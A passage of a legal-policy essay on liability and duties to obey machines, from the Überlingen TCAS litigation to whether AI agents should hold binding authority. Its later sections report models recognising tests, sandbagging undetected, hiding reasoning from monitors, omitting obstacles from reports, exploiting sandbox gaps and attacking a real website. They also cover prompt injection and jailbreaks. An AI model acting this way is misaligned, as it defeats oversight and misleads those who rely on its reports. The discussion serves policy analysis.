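The criminal case after the Überlingen collision was about those earlier mistakes. In August 2006, Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, with negligent manslaughter. The controller on duty was not among them. A man who had lost family members in the collision had killed him in February 2004, three months before the German investigators published their report.

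On 4 September 2007, the district court in Bülach convicted three managers and the project leader of that night's maintenance work, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022). The managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the project leader a suspended fine of 13,500 Swiss francs. Partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice, the court acquitted the other four defendants, including the controller who had been resting, and nobody appealed.

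The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. The judge instead found that the managers had taken too little care by leaving one controller in charge, Deutsche Welle's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reported. The court thus punished people who could have changed the staffing. Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, partly because that person had not known how the work was organised. That reason is troubling because it rewards senior managers for not finding out.

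Skyguide settled with victims' families in 2003 and 2004. Fifty-one relatives continued to seek more, but the Swiss Federal Court found the amounts in line with comparable cases, Swissinfo reported. In July 2006, a regional court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, because Germany had let a Swiss company control its airspace without a valid legal basis. Germany appealed the ruling.

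### The case against the TCAS makers

Relatives of 30 of the dead also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS units. American courts declined to hear the case because they considered another country's courts more suitable, so the relatives sued in Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination. The Spanish courts applied New Jersey law to Honeywell and Arizona law to ACSS because the companies were based there.

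The relatives alleged three defects:

- TCAS should have reversed its instructions when the Tupolev kept descending, and told the Boeing to climb.
- The companies should have replaced software that could reverse an RA only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in altitude.
- The pilot's manual did not make clear that an RA takes priority over a controller's instruction.

The table combines the results from *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) and *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015).

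| | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Not proved | Defect | Defect |
| Old software | Not proved | Defect | Makers not liable |
| Unclear manual | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Total award | $10.5 million | $66.5 million | ACSS's share halved |

The missing reversal matters most for a duty to obey, because it left the Boeing's crew following an RA that had become wrong. The companies argued that TCAS had created no danger and had at worst failed to help. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) rejected this in its final ruling, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), holding that the maker of a safety device such as an airbag is liable when a defect stops it from preventing the harm it exists to prevent.

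The court excused the companies for the old software because they had no legal power to change it. An FAA standard from December 1998 specified how TCAS had to work, and units from different makers had to coordinate with each other. Engineers proposed a correction in 2000, but the FAA did not approve an improved version until April 2009. This part of the ruling is fair to the companies, but it exposes a serious gap, because for almost nine years only the authorities could remove a known weakness, and they faced little risk of paying for the delay.

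The court also upheld the finding that the Tupolev's crew were not legally at fault. The controller had sounded confident and had reported traffic at two o'clock, which did not match the aircraft on their TCAS display, so they could reasonably have concluded that TCAS had missed another aircraft. The lower courts had found that the makers' manual shaped the airline's. SKYbrary lists a recommendation from the German investigators that the maker rewrite its own manual unambiguously.

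The court was less convincing on whether a clearer manual would have saved anyone. It relied on common experience that good warnings prevent harm, but the airline's manual already prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory. The international rule is now explicit, so a crew that disobeyed today would find it much harder to avoid blame. Making a duty to obey clearer therefore tends to shift liability for disobedience from the equipment maker towards the airline.

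Finally, the court held that air traffic control in Zurich had contributed as much to the accident as the TCAS defects. ACSS and Honeywell were liable for the same defects, but the court applied the law of the state where each was based. Arizona law let it assign a share of the fault to Skyguide, which was not a defendant, so it halved the awards against ACSS. New Jersey law did not allow this, so the awards against Honeywell stayed the same.

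### The person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the fairness problem by giving immunity to the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge". While an authorised car drives itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. They are still responsible for other things, such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

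The Act makes the company that obtains authorisation for the car responsible for the driving. The company must keep the car up to the required standard, and the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, and senior managers can also be guilty of it.

The immunity covers only criminal offences. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay anyone hurt when the car causes an accident while driving itself, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to prove a software defect against a large company before they are paid. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

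The user's immunity from prosecution would be worth little if the car could hand over control a few seconds before a crash.

American law has no equivalent national scheme. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written for US senators, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2026) argues that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are their drivers, acting through machines and through people, such as the remote staff who help a stuck car. Victims could then try to prove that the car did not drive as a careful driver would, which is much easier than proving a fault in its code.

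Smith also describes a fatal 2019 crash involving Tesla's driver assistance. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, who would have had to go to private arbitration under their contracts. If the law required people to travel in automated cars, it would have to ban such terms, since passengers could not avoid them by driving themselves.

### When meeting a standard blocks a claim

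US federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. Since people usually sue carmakers under state law, a federal safety standard can defeat their claims. Congress specified that meeting a standard does not by itself free a manufacturer from liability, but the Supreme Court has held that some claims still conflict with federal policy.

Smith contrasts two of its cases. In *Geier* (2000), the standard let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The regulator had deliberately sought a mix of devices, so the court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag. In *Williamson* (2011), the regulator had let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt in some seats, but mainly because of cost, so a claim over a lap-only belt could proceed.

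The Supreme Court of Arizona applied this reasoning to automatic emergency braking (AEB) in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). A Jeep sold without AEB had run into the back of a car and killed a child. The manufacturer argued that the family's claim conflicted with NHTSA's policy of encouraging AEB through manufacturers' voluntary promises. The court let the claim proceed because NHTSA had adopted no rule that a verdict could contradict. The agency had chosen not to require AEB, but it had not decided that manufacturers must remain free to leave it out.

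NHTSA's later AEB standard will change the legal position once it applies. The standard forbids an off switch, so a claim that a car should have had one would almost certainly fail. A claim that the car braked for no reason should survive, since a manufacturer can meet the standard and still reduce false alarms. The standard also leaves open whether a driver may cancel the braking, and NHTSA gave no sign of wanting a variety of designs, so *Williamson* is probably the better guide on that point. The less choice the regulator gives carmakers, the more protection they get, as with the TCAS makers in Spain.

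Congress may extend pre-emption. Smith lists a dozen questions left open by the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill on automated vehicles, including whether complying with some of its provisions could free a company from ordinary liability.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and certain other losses caused by a defect, even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. Bauer notes that courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Victims' relatives in a case like Überlingen would gain a lot, because manufacturers know far more than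 they do about how the equipment works.

But the directive helps less when the law dictates the design, because a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, so it provides no compensation to someone who loses a benefit because a program wrongly rejected their claim.

It leaves out most claims against the organisations that use the machine, such as an employer that orders staff to follow a faulty system. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in some of those cases. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports no replacement. Victims must rely on each country's negligence law.

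### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A pilot or safety driver who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez was at fault, but so was Uber, for relying on one bored person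 to make up for the emergency braking it had disabled.

Courts sometimes hold companies liable. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. A French court cleared Air France and Airbus in 2023, but an appeal court later convicted both of corporate manslaughter, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter*. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. Both companies said they would appeal again. The maximum fines were equal to a few minutes of either company's revenue, so the conviction did much more to assign blame than to deter.

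A clear duty to obey can protect people from being blamed for a machine's failures. A pilot who followed a collision-avoidance advisory can point to the rule that required it. A supervisor who must let the machine work but step in whenever it fails is in the worst position, because any accident can look like a failure to step in.

### Strict liability or a compensation fund

Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, is easier to justify for a compulsory machine than for an ordinary product. Someone who must obey a machine cannot refuse it or use it cautiously, as a buyer can with a risky product, so only the manufacturer and the regulator can reduce its errors.

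Strict liability still needs limits. Suppose a group of cars would have 100 crashes without automatic emergency braking (AEB), and AEB prevents 80 of them but causes two new ones by braking needlessly. If the manufacturer had to pay for all 22 crashes, it would pay for 20 that would have happened anyway. Strict liability should cover the two that AEB caused, and any of the 20 in which the system failed to do what the standard requires.

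If each crash costs $500,000, compensating the victims of the two new crashes costs $1 million, while the 80 prevented crashes save $40 million. The benefits of a good mandate easily exceed the cost of compensating the people it harms. If they did not, the legislature should not have imposed the mandate.

Strict liability works less well where the state dictates the design, as with the TCAS software, because the manufacturer would raise its price but could not correct the defect. A compensation fund suits that case better. The United States has had one for vaccines since the 1980s. It pays for certain injuries without proof of fault, and is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented. A similar levy on each aircraft or car could compensate people harmed by a mandated design.

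The main objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to improve. The fund could recover its payments from a manufacturer whose equipment did not meet the specification, and the state could pay part of the bill when the specification itself was wrong. But taxpayers would bear the state's share, so officials might not feel much pressure. Publishing every claim, with the date the regulator first learned of the fault, might do more to speed up a correction like the one that took until 2009.

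Official decisions do not require a separate fund. A government that forces its staff to follow a program should pay wrongly refused benefits with interest and compensate people for the consequences, such as an eviction.

Both approaches need someone who can estimate the risk. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for organisations using AI agents would discourage their use if the organisations could not insure against it. They promote their own system for managing that risk, but the problem is real. Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI entered insurance policies in January 2026. An insurer may refuse cover because it cannot tell how often a machine fails, or because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A legislature should have an answer to both problems before it requires anyone to obey the machine.

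## Giving binding authority to learned AI systems

Both insurance problems are worse with today's general AI models. These are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data instead of from rules that engineers wrote. The same model may draft contracts and repair databases. Developers call a model an agent when it carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. A legislature that wanted people to defer to a general agent would lack most of the kinds of evidence that supported earlier mandates, though it could have good evidence for some narrower functions.

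### Comparing AI with earlier mandates

The mandates described so far had some or all of seven features. The table compares two uses of AI against these features. The first is a cyber-defence program that disconnects a computer from an office network when it detects signs of an attack. The second is a general agent that does whatever work the office gives it.

| Feature | Cyber-defence program | General agent |
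|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | No |
| Agreed measure of success | Mostly: attacks stopped, needless disconnections | For some tasks only |
| Too little time for human judgement | Often | Seldom, unless opponents also use AI |
| Need for coordination | Sometimes, between networks under the same attack | Mostly with other agents |
| Known failure modes | Partly, since attackers look for new ones | Few |
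| Stable certified software | Possible, but it dates quickly | Not at present |
| Working fallback | Yes, staff can reconnect the computer | Only if people keep doing the work |

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, already gives one narrow program binding authority. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches its models during tests. If the software detects a model trying to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to approve the block, and a mistaken one does little more than interrupt a test.

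Whether the program should act without approval depends on the costs of delay and error. Suppose that waiting five minutes for a person during a real attack does $50,000 of damage, and that needlessly disconnecting an office computer costs $500. Even if the person would always judge correctly, acting at once is better when more than about one alarm in 100 is real. If the program could also disconnect the controls of a power station, where a needless disconnection costs $5 million and delay does the same $50,000 of damage, more than about 99 alarms in 100 would have to be real. A law could reasonably require automatic disconnection in the first case and forbid it in the second, even though the program is equally accurate in both.

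No such line is available for a general agent. Lange defines an artificial authority relative to a particular domain and time, and an agent that accepts any job has no fixed domain. Its record in writing software is weak evidence of how well it would allocate hospital beds. People may also disagree about what counts as success. An agent told to shorten a waiting list could arrange more operations or remove patients who had failed to answer a letter.

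AI agents work too fast for people to follow, but often only because someone chose to run them that way. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds checking each of 10,000 actions would need 83 hours. An office can usually let the agent wait until morning, whereas the crews of two converging aircraft have half a minute to act and cannot extend it. Cyber-defence differs from office work because the attacker sets the pace.

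The need for coordination is also a weak reason to require people to defer to agents. Blycha and colleagues ask what should happen when several agents in one organisation conflict. Someone will need to write a rule for which agent yields to which, but that rule does not require a person to yield to any of them.

Attackers make the failure modes harder to list. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to redirect an agent that reads it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 per cent in the previous model to 99.79 per cent. Despite this large improvement, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 330 attempts if each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success. The sensor faults that set off MCAS were accidental,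 but an attacker can search for an agent's weak point and would have more to gain from finding it if officials had to obey the agent.

### New versions and old evidence

The makers of TCAS waited almost nine years for permission to correct a known weakness. Learned systems have the opposite problem, because new versions come out quickly. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next versions, followed 75 days later.

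*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that second report's main findings. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant in places to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, and adjusted both models in response. A regulator therefore can't assume that a newer version is at least as safe in every respect as the one it approved. The omissions would matter a lot under a duty to obey, because an official who had to accept an agent's conclusion would rely on its report to learn that a file had been missing.

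An AI system's behaviour also depends on the product built around the model. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks without the extra safeguards, such as classifiers, that its products include. Another product could combine the same model with weaker safeguards. Within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used it to power "dots", always-on agents that the company describes as "built to handle everything". Approving a model would provide little evidence about how such a product behaves.

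The pace of releases makes strong evidence hard to collect. By the rule of three, a regulator would need about 300,000 decisions without a serious failure to show that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, that takes 300 days, four times as long as OpenAI took to replace its model. Evidence about the old version is still somewhat informative about the new one, but nobody can reliably say how much.

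Freezing the software would solve this for a benefits calculation. It would work less well for cyber-defence, because attackers would keep adapting while the program stayed the same.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a train's brakes, which respond the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, a language model may detect signs that a task is a test and behave differently. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did.

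Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of tests and makes no serious mistakes in those, but makes one in 2 per cent of all other tasks. In 1,000 tests, examiners would see about two serious mistakes instead of 20. Running 100,000 tests would make them more confident in the measured rate, but that rate would still be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent. Their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers wrote that code deliberately, so investigators could find it and ask who ordered it. Training an AI system can produce similar behaviour that nobody intended and no line of code describes.

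Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave worse outside one. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation and flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the previous model, which is real evidence of improvement. But OpenAI looks for reasoning about graders and monitors in the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, so it may miss any awareness of them that the model doesn't write down. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

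The opposite confusion, mistaking the real world for a simulation, can also do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. This was partly human error, because people had set up the tests wrongly, but a system that the law requires people to defer to should be able to handle such mistakes without doing harm.

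Anthropic also had automated monitors search the transcripts of its recent internal tests. In tests run inside its sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, the monitors found no cases of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. They found that models had exploited mistakes in the sandbox's configuration, but this did not compromise any system outside it. A duty to obey a machine gives it authority within limits, so the law would have to assume that a model may exploit any gap it finds in those limits.

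Newer models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than the previous model and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at such evasion in some tests. A legislature would require deference to a model because it was more capable than people, but such a model might also be harder to monitor.

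### Copies with the same faults

As with self-driving cars, a fault in a model can affect every copy at once. If a thousand offices used the same model, they could all reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement might even look like evidence that the answer was right.

An agency might hope to solve this by having a second AI check the first. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, gives a formula for the chance that someone establishes an AI's failure:

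*θ* = *θ*₀ × (1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ*₀ is the chance that an independent checker exposes an error, *ξ* is how far both systems rely on the same underlying model, and *κ* is the share of errors they have in common. Suppose an independent checker would expose 80 per cent of errors. If both systems use the same model throughout (*ξ* = 1) and share half their errors (*κ* = 0.5), the figure falls to 40 per cent. A rule that accepted AI review in place of human review would therefore have to take account of which models the two systems came from, and regulators would need to measure how much their real errors overlap.

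### When a human check only adds delay

These problems are reasons to distrust the machine, but they do not make a person a good safeguard. Most of the bail judges and hiring managers discussed earlier made results worse when they overrode a program, and AI has improved a great deal since those studies. As AI improves, a reviewer has to be better at spotting errors for overrides to help. Bauer adds that people become worse at overseeing a system when the system is good. For example, a clerk who must approve thousands of correct actions to find one wrong one will probably stop reading them.

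In mathematics, an independent check can replace that clerk. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which ran to 17 million lines (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). No one could have checked a proof that long by reading it, but Lean, a much simpler program than Claude, verifies every step, so people can accept the result without trusting Claude. Where this kind of check exists, a person's signature adds only delay. But no program can verify whether a disability claimant deserves the benefit of the doubt.

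Blycha and colleagues propose something similar for law. They argue that courts work too slowly and too late to govern agents, so legal limits must apply at the moment an agent acts. In their design, a register ties every agent to a responsible person or company, software checks proposed actions against written rules, and the agent's authority can be revoked. People would exercise their judgement when they write the rules. This works much better for spending limits or access to records than for words like "reasonable", which someone still has to interpret.

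They also argue that, under existing duties, a responsible director or official could not deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. But the same duty of care can favour deferring to AI. Once automatic defences stop attacks that people are too slow to stop, a company that insists on human approval could look as careless as the tug owners who sailed without radios. Organisations might then defer to AI for fear of lawsuits, even if no legislature has set an evidence threshold.

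### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies publicly disagree about how far authority should pass to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars and argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once AI demonstrably prevents more harm.

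Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to turn life-critical cases over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by criteria derived from human values. The article also included Amodei's remark that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for people to keep agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

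Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he complained that the article had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds the denial unconvincing given Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements.

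Amodei's distinction is a good one, and the February remark fits it. A train's automatic brake makes a life-critical decision without governing anyone. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the distinction, though Amodei offered it as one possibility, not a recommendation. The distinction is also hard to apply to official decisions. A program that decides every benefit claim completes a task, but it also does much of what a government does for its poorest citizens. When deciding whether to require people to defer to a program, it is more useful to ask who chose its goal and who can revoke its authority.

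The companies' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of 30 November, support building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive writing in a personal capacity in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), examines how people can keep control of their institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people in the industry expect machines to take over because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that the companies' only workable alternative to handing over control is not to build superintelligence.

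Even if that is right, it is not a reason for the law to require deference. The law need not require a handover that will happen anyway, and forcing people to obey these systems could help bring about an avoidable one.

### Safeguards for a mandate

A legislature that still wanted to make an AI system's output binding could limit the risk. Approval should cover one version of the whole system, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the limits on what it may do. Any change would require new tests, but urgent corrections would have a fast route, so that known faults did not stay in use for years. A simple, separately certified program could enforce the limits, so the regulator would not have to rely on the learned system to respect them.

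The system should begin with no authority. For some months it could produce answers on live cases while officials decided those cases without seeing its answers. If the system and the officials differed in 2 per cent of 50,000 cases, independent reviewers would have 1,000 disagreements to examine. Most earlier mandates lacked this comparison. Using live cases also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. If the system did well, its authority could grow in stages, starting with decisions that are easy to reverse. Automated systems gained authority in stages on Washington's Metro and in Utah's prescribing pilot.

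When law requires people to defer to an AI system, its operators should report harmful errors, near misses and cases where someone correctly overrode the system within days. Operators should also look for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four models that had reached the open internet, The Next Web reported. The regulator should be able to see the developer's unpublished evidence and suspend every copy of the system at once.

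People must also keep enough skill to take over from the AI. Bauer points out that outsiders can see whether an organisation has assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor guide to whether the overseer can do the job. Regular practice on real cases would be a better guide, but it adds errors when the AI is more accurate than people. If the AI errs in 1 per cent of cases and people in 5 per cent, giving people a random 5 per cent of the work raises the overall error rate from 1 to 1.2 per cent. That increase seems acceptable for the sake of a fallback, except where a single error could kill someone. Staff doing that work should practise on past cases instead.

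Finally, the system's authority should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence. Agencies would soon depend on the system, so there would be strong pressure to renew it automatically. The statute could reduce that pressure by letting staff keep using an expired system for advice while making the decisions themselves.
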